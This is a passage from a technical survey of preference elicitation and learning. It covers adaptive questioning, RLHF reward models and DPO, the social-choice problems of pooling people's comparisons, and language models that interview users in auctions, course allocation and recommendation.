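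The researchers tested this on 2,000 partly simulated patients and a simulated clinician, starting with 20 random comparisons. When the treatments differed mildly, the method's mean squared error after 80 comparisons was 0.0024, or a typical error of about 5 percentage points in the probability. The typical error was about 9 points with a standard method for learning the whole preference model, and 10 with random questions. A method designed to predict the clinician's answers for pairs of patients was off by about 7 points, but by 150 comparisons it was nearly as accurate as the researchers' method.

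When the two treatments had almost identical outcomes, all three adaptive methods did about equally well. Giordani and colleagues warn that concentrating on the target population may make the learned preferences less accurate for groups that are rare in it. They also model a single average clinician, though real clinicians disagree.

A system can also choose questions to find the single best alternative. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, ask respondents how many times better one alternative is than another. After each answer, their method updates the ranking, then asks for a comparison between the top-ranked alternative and the highest-ranked one not yet compared with it. In simulations with 15 alternatives and moderate noise, the method found the best alternative 68% of the time after 30 of the 105 possible comparisons.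 A design that chose questions to estimate all 15 values accurately found it 61% of the time, no better than random questions.

When alternatives are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so the system can also stop asking questions at that point. It stops once the estimated chance that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best alternative is 10% or less. With a limit on the number of extra questions, this rule saved 11% to 36% of them. Many runs still reached the limit, including 72% of those with 15 alternatives and the most noise.

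### Unreliable and missing answers

Adaptive methods use earlier answers to choose each new question, so an error can affect every question that follows. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of repeated choices between risky options. If this means that two answers to the same question agree about 80% of the time, each answer matches the person's usual choice about 89% of the time. A method that rules out half the possibilities after each reply would then have about a 55% chance of making no mistake in five questions. Bayesian methods are safer because a surprising answer makes a possibility less likely without ruling it out.

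Chen and Liu estimate the size of these errors together with the respondent's utility function, which they require to increase with money, but more slowly as the amount grows. Their method works on choices already collected, though their error bounds also suggest which gambles are most useful to ask about.

Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. In a common model that represents users and items as points in a space, answers become more reliable as the two items move farther apart, so an adaptive system favours comparisons between very different items. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are unsure about very dissimilar items as well as nearly identical ones. In its model, the noise in judging an item grows with the item's distance from what the user wants.

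The two items in the most informative pair then lie on either side of the system's best guess about the user, a moderate distance apart, in the direction where the guess is least certain. This direction is the longest axis of the uncertainty ellipse, the axis that E-optimality is meant to shorten. The system can construct such a pair without scoring every possible one. If it has to use existing items, such as written summaries, it looks for a pair close to the ideal one.

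A respondent may also skip a question, especially if it offers many options. Fukuda and Inoue simulated a survey about seven products in which each question asked for a favourite from some or all of them. Choosing questions by expected information gain alone gave a squared error of 0.01519 after 100 questions, worse than the 0.01304 from random questions. They then multiplied the gain by the chance of getting an answer, estimated from earlier response rates. This reduced the error to 0.01192. A faster search that checked only some of the possible questions did about as well, at 0.01171. The method assumes that preferences stay fixed during the survey, which may be harder to defend for moral judgments than for products.

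## Chat assistants trained on people's choices between two answers

Unlike a sushi survey with a fixed menu, a chat assistant can answer any prompt in countless ways. Companies that train assistants therefore need a preference model that can also score answers nobody has compared. Their usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model itself, learns from these choices to score any answer, and the company then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

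### The reward model as a random utility model

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. A reward model is a Bradley–Terry model with these scores as the average utilities. Economists know it as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Training looks for the network weights that make the observed choices most probable, which are also the weights that minimise the *Bradley–Terry loss*. For one comparison,

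loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))))

The loss is log 2, or 0.69, when both answers have the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

A GRUM calculates utilities from attributes a researcher selected, such as price, while a reward model calculates them from the text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the network takes the prompt and the answer as input, and its output at the last token (the final unit of text) is the score. The network gets no information about the respondent, so it gives everyone the same utilities. The theorem that rules out lower peaks for a GRUM doesn't apply to a reward model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

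As in any Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine only differences in score, and here only between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how the resulting assistant behaves, instead of reading its scores as utilities. A reward model can predict poorly even on its training data. After training on 8,000 comparisons, a small reward model in *OR Else* (2026) scored the preferred answer higher in only 60–61% of its training pairs.

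Once it has a reward model, the company trains the assistant to maximise

average score − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

The second term is a penalty that keeps the assistant's answers similar to those it gave before this training. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by solving this formula for the score. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the derivation. If π is the probability that the assistant gives an answer and π₀ is the starting model's probability, then

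r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences in score, so c(x) cancels and the developer can train the assistant on the comparisons directly. Suppose λ = 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The assistant's probabilities then correspond to a prediction that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. DPO thus makes the same assumption about human choice as a reward model does, and suffers in the same way if the assumption is wrong.

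### What current developers do with comparisons

Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017, using people's choices between short clips of a program's behaviour. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to instruction-following language models in 2022. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes how Anthropic then asked people to compare answers on stated principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's later method, Constitutional AI, used a written set of principles to guide the comparisons.

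Developers today may train an assistant without collecting new human choices. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, has an RLHF stage alongside separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and coding. The RLHF stage uses prompts from a public Anthropic dataset but not the human choices recorded there. An open reward model scores the new answers instead, so any human judgment influences the assistant only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* warns that these scores are noisy and that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

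Anthropic said in 2026 that it uses a constitution, a document about how its assistant Claude should behave, at several stages of training. Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. Anthropic also changed its safety training substantially after the Claude 4 models, including the training data, the practice environments and the rewards. Pairwise comparisons remain the standard data for reward models, but a language model may now make the choices instead of a person, with the same loss function.

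### When people who differ are pooled

Suppose 60% of users favour answer A by 2 units of utility, while the other 40% favour answer B by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user in the first group chooses A with probability 0.881, and a user in the second group does so with probability 0.00005. If a company pools their choices, the share that favours A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.53

A therefore gets the higher score, by 0.11. Yet average utility favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

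Pooling the data hides how strongly the minority prefers B, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If the second group favoured B by only 3 units, the two answers would have equal average utility, and A would win 55% of comparisons instead of 53%. A would also win 53% if every user favoured it by 0.11 units. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooling doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how the developer samples, models and fits the choices.

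The figure of 2.8 is open to dispute. A Bradley–Terry utility measures how consistently someone chooses, so adding utilities across people assumes that equal consistency means equal benefit. A user who is decisive by temperament would count for more than a hesitant user with as much at stake.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that the last stage of training can magnify a small difference in score. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, A's lead of 0.11 raises its share to 76% when λ is 0.1 and to 99.7% when λ is 0.02.

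### Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which other answers people compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or which instructions they followed. They proved that with hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any score to any answer.

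At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A > B > C, the other 40% rank them B > C > A, and all of them always choose accordingly. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, but it would have scored A higher than B if users had not been asked about C.

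This also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. A company collecting comparisons for a reward model has no equivalent of the payments that reward honesty in an auction.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

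Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count does give the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. But they also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the grant applicants, but the researchers note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

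### Answers that everyone prefers

Methods of pooling can also be judged by conditions that any reasonable result should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it. The three-answer example breaks the second condition, because the majority ranking is A, B, C but B gets the highest score.

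Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its fixed features, and assumed that each respondent ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features. They proved that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss can break both conditions, even when every respondent ranks every answer. The same is true of a wide range of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds when the value is corrected.

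Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with one respondent to explain how a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the respondent gives detail a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. Answer P has one unit more detail than answer Q. Answer R has 0.01 units less detail than Q and 0.01 more accuracy. The respondent therefore ranks them P, R, Q. If the overall size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail, because the two comparisons with P involve much larger differences than the one between R and Q. The model then scores R below Q, although the only respondent prefers R.

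When several respondents disagree, the weights need no explicit limit. Every large difference in score between two answers produces a high loss for someone who chose the lower-scored one, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with a fixed width and bounded weights. They proved that it holds for weighted sums in an idealised dataset, where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can fail even there. A model that can give any score to any answer satisfies Pareto optimality under the Bradley–Terry loss, so large reward models may violate it less often than these theorems suggest.

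Ge and colleagues propose a different rule based on the *Copeland score*, the number of other answers that an answer beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that a weighted sum can place there, and never places an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. This satisfies both conditions, but the developer needs to know which answer the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. There are 4,950 pairs for 100 answers, and distinguishing a 53% majority from an even split takes roughly 1,000 replies for a single pair. A sample can suggest but not prove that a preference is unanimous.

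Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a correction to each answer's score, and minimise the total correction needed to satisfy the conditions. Corrections don't carry over to new answers, so a second version of their method also reduces the errors that the weighted sum makes without corrections. On a real dataset that recorded who made each choice, this weighted sum went against 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

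### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from pooling by its *distortion*:

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility achieved

The analysis covers one prompt at a time and takes the worst case over all populations of users. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry model, in which β sets how reliably everyone's choices follow their utilities.

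The 60/40 example fits this framework if we divide its utilities by 10, set β to 10, and give each user's less-liked answer a utility of 0. A then has an average utility of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and B has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An assistant that always gives A has a distortion of 0.4/0.12, or about 3.3.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

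(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10. Their proof uses a population in which all comparisons look like coin tosses. With β = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The strong preferences of the few exactly balance the weak preferences of the many, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has about five times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

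*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does this without scores. This improves the worst case but doesn't recover the lost information. In the 60/40 example, it would also choose A, which wins 53% of the time.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most with its square. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. A few users who love B can raise its score above A's, even if most users slightly prefer A. The penalty keeps the assistant from switching to C, so it gives B, the worse of the two answers it can choose. DPO has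 the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that this exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. If the two have the same distribution and the developer caps extreme scores, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate. This is a strong reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers. A developer who borrows an existing reward model, as in *Rufus-Air*, cannot control which answers people compared.

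The same problem affects leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often. This concerns them because the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

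### Measuring disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version estimates the mean and variance of each answer's score, much like the normal model that Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted to sushi rankings in 2012. A large variance suggests that people disagree about the answer.

They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution did so for 13%. Without this cautious scoring, the distributional model did so for 32%, so the improvement came from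 the scoring method. With it, the model correctly predicted which answer people found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

This remedy needs no extra comparisons and no record of who made them. But it cannot reveal average utility, because the impossibility theorem applies to any method that uses only such data.

Asking people for more than a choice can provide some of the missing information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) develops a way to train reward models on graded replies. Such replies could show that B's supporters find it much better while A's find it only slightly better. But respondents then have to make a finer judgment each time, and they may not all use the grades in the same way. Grades for single pairs would also not capture priorities that depend on how a rule treats all cases together, which Flanigan and Si (2026) discuss in *Internal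 Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

### Different answers for different users

A personalised reward model can score the same answer differently for different people, so it doesn't have to average their preferences. If the assistant in the 60/40 example knew which group each user belonged to, it could give everyone their favourite answer. The average rescaled utility would then be 0.52, compared with 0.4 for the best single answer.

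Personalisation requires data that links choices to people or groups. When Li and colleagues tried to sort pairwise comparisons into three or four hidden groups without such links, they did no better than guessing. Training a separate model for each user would require many comparisons from that user. Researchers reduce the number required by assuming that users fall into clusters or that their preferences share a simple structure, or by predicting a new group's preferences from a few examples.

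The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) needs only one comparison from each user, along with the user's membership in groups the developer has defined in advance. Because groups can overlap, ten of them could produce up to 1,024 combinations. That is too many to learn separately, so the method keeps one mix of answers for each group. It gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes, then updates those mixes and their weights after each comparison.

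With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the penalty permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group, so covering a group with 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons as covering the whole population to the same accuracy.

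Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns one mix for everyone, did worse for that group than no learning at all. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the worst-off group's distortion was 1.07 under the method and 1.36 under Nash learning. The researchers chose the groups after looking at a separate part of the data and included some with unusual tastes, which favours a method that tells groups apart.

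### Choosing which answers to compare

The same study tested adaptive questioning. Passive sampling picks each pair of answers at random, while policy-adaptive sampling draws one answer from the mix the system would currently serve to that user and the other at random from the rest. Policy-adaptive sampling is simpler than maximising expected information gain, and it concentrates the comparisons on answers that users are likely to receive. The study's system learns directly which answers to serve, without a reward model, but developers who collect data for a reward model also have to choose which pairs to compare.

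The number of comparisons proven to be enough for a given accuracy with m answers is proportional to m(m − 1)/2 under passive sampling and to m − 1 under adaptive sampling. The ratio is m/2, so adaptive sampling should need a third as many comparisons for six answers and a fiftieth as many for 100. These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual saving may differ.

In the tests, adaptive sampling reduced the worst-off group's distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 for coffee and from 1.099 to 1.070 for the answers about the sky. Both improvements were statistically clear but much smaller than the gain from treating groups separately. For the sky answers, adaptive sampling needed 674 comparisons, about half of the total, to match the final result of passive sampling. For coffee, it was not consistently better in the early rounds. The two versions also scaled their updates differently, so the choice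 of pairs may not account for the whole difference.

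## Language models that ask the questions: auctions, course allocation and recommendation

The systems described so far accept answers only in a fixed format, such as a value, a bundle or a choice between two options. A language model can ask questions in ordinary words and interpret ordinary replies, and one reply may settle many formal questions at once. Suppose a bidder in an auction of six items says that the headphones are useless without the tablet. Then the headphones add nothing to any of the 16 bundles that include them but not the tablet. Researchers have tried this approach in auctions, course allocation and recommendation, but in most of their tests the answers came from another language model or a formula, not from people.

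### Bidding through a proxy

Huang and colleagues placed a language model between each bidder and the auctioneer in a version of Lahaie and Parkes's auction. Each bidder has a proxy that lists the bundles they want and their values, as a DNF preference. As in the original auction, the auctioneer offers bundles at prices based on these lists, and the proxies of dissatisfied bidders update their lists until everyone accepts. The result is a *competitive equilibrium*, meaning a division of the goods and a set of prices at which no bidder would prefer to buy a different bundle.

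The standard proxy uses no language model and updates its list by removing items from a bundle one at a time, as in Angluin's algorithm. In an auction with n items, learning a bidder's full list B takes at most |B| demand queries and |B| × n value queries, where |B| is the number of bundles on the list. For ten bundles and six items, the limit is 70 questions, more than the 63 needed to value every non-empty bundle directly.

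Huang and colleagues compared this proxy with three that use a language model, each extending the one before. They counted how many interactions with the bidder each proxy needed for the auction to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Interactions to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| Item stripping, no language model | 10 |
| Language model chooses the next value or demand query | About 10 |
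| It also estimates the value of bundles nobody has asked about | 4 |
| It also begins with one open question | 2 |

Letting a language model choose the queries made little difference, so the improvement came from the estimates and the open-ended question. The proxy reports only 75% of each estimate, so a guess of $60 becomes $45. The auction's prices follow the reported values, and a guess that is too high could make a bidder lose a suitable bundle or pay more for one than it is worth. The language model also has to estimate the value of every bundle separately, which is manageable for the 64 bundles in these auctions, but 20 items would require about a million estimates per bidder.

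Estimates alone may never lead to the best division. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid proxy that switches to item stripping after ten rounds and shrinks its remaining guesses by 5% each round. It approximated the bidder's values sooner than item stripping alone, but reached the exact values about ten steps later.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 27 bidders in these auctions, who competed in groups of three for electronics, jams and chutneys, or scooters and bicycles. The same model ran the proxies, so no person took part. Each simulated bidder had a written description with dollar values for some bundles and a procedure for valuing the others, so one open question could draw out much of the valuation. A real bidder may have no such procedure to report. The count also treats a long reply to an open question as a single interaction, so the fivefold reduction in interactions does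 not show that effort fell by the same factor.

Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned similar values to the bundles when it read the same descriptions. This shows that different language models interpret the descriptions alike, but not that people value goods this way. The researchers also assume that bidders are honest, and point out that it is hard even to define a profitable lie when bidders can say anything.

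### Course schedules from one written statement

Business schools face a similar problem when they allocate places on courses. Wharton and Columbia use Course Match, a system that gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices that roughly balance demand with the available seats. Students enter a value for each course and can adjust for pairs that go well or badly together. In a laboratory experiment by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler, students made little use of these adjustments and sometimes seemed to make outright mistakes. A later system also asks students to compare whole schedules, and fits a neural network to their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula.

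Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, had a language model answer these comparisons between schedules. The student writes a single statement about their preferences, such as that two courses complement each other, or that two others overlap but the student needs at least one of them. The language model then uses the statement to answer about 300 comparisons. When asked only to choose, it picked the schedule the student preferred about 60% of the time. This rose to 72% when the prompt made it first list the courses in both schedules, then the complements, then the overlaps.

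The gain also depended on how the comparisons were chosen. The most successful method keeps ten neural networks that fit the answers so far but disagree elsewhere, and uses them to pick schedules that might be the student's best. It produced nearly twice the gain of random comparisons, while choosing comparisons meant to yield the most information did no better than random.

The average value of the students' schedules was 19.3% higher than it would have been with their initial entries alone, although 26% of the simulated students ended up with a worse schedule. In the same simulator, the earlier system achieved a 14.2% gain when students answered 20 comparisons. When the researchers roughly halved the number of mistakes students made at the start, the 19.3% gain fell to 3.9% and was no longer statistically significant. They gave every course unlimited seats, so the test measures how well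 the system finds a student's favourite schedule, not how well it handles competition for places.

### Why answers can be wrong so often

Soumalias and colleagues argue that the language model's answers need only be right more than half the time. To see why, suppose the answers are right with probability a, and the neural network being trained gives the correct answer probability p. Take a simple loss equal to the probability that the network gave to the opposite of the recorded answer. This is 1 − p when the recorded answer is right and p when it is wrong, so the expected loss is

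a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − (2a − 1)p

If the accuracy a is above one half, the loss falls as p rises, so training still pushes the network towards the correct answer. At 72% accuracy, for example, the expected loss is 0.72 − 0.44p. At 50%, the loss doesn't depend on p, so the network learns nothing from the answers.

The usual Bradley–Terry loss is logarithmic and much more sensitive to mistakes. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, a wrong recorded answer produces a loss of 4.6 under the logarithmic loss but only 0.99 under the simple one. Soumalias and colleagues used a loss from a family that ranges between these two. It gave the 19.3% gain, while the logarithmic loss gave 8.3%. Their proof treats the whole family as if it had the property shown above, but only the simple loss has it exactly.

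The argument also requires errors to be equally likely on every comparison, but some comparisons can be harder than others. The researchers argue in their proof that equal error rates follow automatically because each comparison has only two possible answers, but that only means there is one way to be wrong. If the language model misreads what the student wrote about two overlapping courses, it may get every comparison involving them wrong, and asking it more questions would then reinforce the mistake. The researchers themselves found that the model was weaker on comparisons that depend on numerical trade-offs.

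Being right slightly more than half the time was not enough in practice, even with evenly spread errors. In a test with artificial answers and independent errors, 70% accuracy raised the value of schedules by 26.5%, 60% accuracy raised it by 4.3%, and 55% accuracy lowered it by 14%. The guarantee applies to the network that best fits the noisy data, but a limited number of poor answers can still outweigh what the student entered. The real language model was slightly more accurate than 70% but produced a smaller gain than the artificial answers at that level, which suggests that its errors were not independent.

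The students and their statements were also simulated. The researchers took numerical preferences from a simulator that reproduces the mistakes seen in Budish and Kessler's experiment, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B turn them into prose. They told it to describe every group of complementary or overlapping courses and leave nothing out. The method still worked with shorter statements, and the gain was 19–22% when ChatGPT replaced Llama in one or both roles. But few real students would describe their preferences so thoroughly, and a comparison can't recover anything omitted from the statement.

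### Questions in open conversation

Work on language models that interview their users largely follows *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which describes an approach called *generative active task elicitation*. GPT-4 asked users questions and used the whole conversation to predict what they would choose. It could ask a reader who enjoys articles about tennis, for instance, whether they want to follow tournaments or improve their own serve.

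The researchers tested three kinds of question. GPT-4 could invent an example, such as an article on fusion cooking, and ask whether the user would read it. It could also ask a general yes-or-no question, such as whether the user likes reading about health, or an open question about the user's hobbies and why they enjoy them. Unlike the adaptive methods that choose from a fixed list of items, GPT-4 could make up a case that nobody had thought of.

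The study recruited 388 people, most of them online, to answer these questions, with 20 to 30 participants for each combination of method and subject. The subjects were article recommendations, rules for valid email addresses, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Participants spent up to five minutes answering and then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments. If it gave a "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

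The language model's questions often led to better predictions than instructions the participants wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that answering questions took less effort than writing or labelling, and raised considerations they had not thought of. These results are the best evidence that people can give useful answers to a language model's questions, though the groups were small and the conversations short.

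GPT-4 had no explicit method for finding the most informative question. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) added one, using a language model to calculate expected information gain. For film recommendations, the model writes several possible descriptions of the user's tastes and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes multiple-choice questions and estimates how a user who fits each description would answer. The system asks the question whose answer should best distinguish between the descriptions.

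The test used 200 written film profiles, with five questions for each. After every answer, the system recommended ten films. A language model given the profile answered the questions and rated the films from 1 to 5. The recommendations scored higher than those from a language model left to choose its own questions, and the advantage was clearest when different kinds of model asked and answered the questions.

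### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM repeats its calculations at every turn, which takes a lot of computation. Other researchers have trained language models to ask good questions directly. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write complete descriptions of people's film tastes from their past ratings. A second language model ordered the facts in each description from general to specific and wrote a question to reveal each one. The researchers then removed the facts one by one, starting with the most specific, and trained a smaller model to ask the question that would restore the next missing fact. The smaller model learned to ask about genres and decades first and about humour or special effects later.

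Another trained language model played the user and could see the profile. The questioner asked up to ten questions, and the researchers then compared the reconstructed profile with the original using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. Training the questioner raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. Scores were lower when an untrained Gemini model played the user, because it more often failed to find answers that were in the profile, so a questioner's score depends partly on which model answers. A high score also doesn't show that the questioner can recommend a film that someone enjoys, because ROUGE only compares wording.

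In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a small statistical program rather than another language model. The program assumes that a user's utility for a film is a weighted sum of eight attributes. It asks for the pairwise comparison with the highest expected information gain, then updates its estimate of the weights with a Bradley–Terry model. The training data were recorded conversations between the program and artificial users.

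After ten comparisons, Llama had to recommend one of 40 films that the user hadn't seen. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite and 0.5 is about average, training improved its recommendation from 0.50 to 0.10, close to the teacher's 0.07. It named the user's favourite film 34.5% of the time, up from 3.2%. Training it to imitate only the teacher's questions raised this to just 8.5%, because the model gathered much of the necessary information but couldn't turn it into a good recommendation. The larger improvement came when Llama also learned to write down the teacher's current estimate of the weights and then a score for each film.

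The respondent here was a formula that multiplied fixed weights by a film's attributes without error, so the teacher's assumptions about utility were correct by design, except that it allowed for a small amount of noise. The skill was also narrow. When the researchers trained Llama on two kinds of task and tested it on a third, such as guessing a secret word, it did about as well as an untrained model or worse.

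### What simulated respondents leave out

With simulated respondents, researchers know the value of every bundle, so they can calculate exactly how close an auction came to the highest possible total. They can also rerun the auction with one part of the method changed. A questioner that can't learn from a patient, consistent respondent is unlikely to do better with people.

A method that works with simulated respondents may not work with people. Much of what makes elicitation hard for people is putting their preferences into words, and a language model that answers from a written profile already has them in words. Simulated respondents also don't get bored or discover halfway through that they want something else. When language models both ask and answer the questions, they may share associations, such as which films appeal to the same viewers, that don't fit a real user. Using two different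 models, as Choudhury and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions of simulated users, then tested it on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewarded the assistant for recovering them through questions. With patient simulated users, training increased the share of hidden details in the assistant's final description from 27.7% to 78.2%.

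In the preregistered human study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered questions until they chose to stop. Each person used the trained assistant in half of their rounds and the untrained one in the other half. The researchers measured how much closer the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request. This improvement was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant. People also answered fewer of its questions, 2.81 per round on average instead of 4.90, and finished in about 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. However, the exchanges contained 267 words per round instead of 195, and the researchers did not measure how tiring participants found them.

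The people also behaved differently from the simulated users. Impatient simulated users stopped answering at a random point, however useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, which would explain why they answered fewer of the better questions. Training on impatient simulated users gave no advantage, even in tests with other impatient simulated users.

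The task was also easier because participants could check a photograph whenever they liked, whereas someone choosing a course or a film may have no such fixed target. The study shows that a questioner trained on simulated users can help people communicate something they already know, but it doesn't test whether the questions help people work out what they want.

### Gaps filled by the model

When a user leaves something out, a language model can ask about it or guess. In simulations by Pranav M R and colleagues, the untrained assistant recovered only 14.8% of the hidden details when it asked nothing. They warn that a model's guesses can reflect stereotypes or how the options are presented. In an earlier experiment they cite, small nudges strongly swayed many language models' choices between products with the same price and rating, but had much less effect when the model had an explicit description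 of the user.

Asking questions helps only if the model uses the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tended to settle too early on a few possibilities, and often suggested ones that earlier answers had ruled out. In Twenty Questions, GPT-4o identified the animal in 93% of games with their full method, but in only 25% when they stopped filtering out guesses that contradicted earlier answers. A wrong guess about someone's taste may be harder to notice than a wrong guess about an animal, and a bidder or student whose proxy answers for them might never see it.

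The model also decides which subjects are worth asking about. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) studied this with 11 open language models acting as interviewers on 71 controversial topics. At each of 100 steps, the interviewer saw seven opinions that the respondent might hold, most of them on the current topic, and pursued the one it rated most worth asking about. The respondent was simulated and confirmed opinions at random, half the time, so differences in behaviour came from the interviewers.

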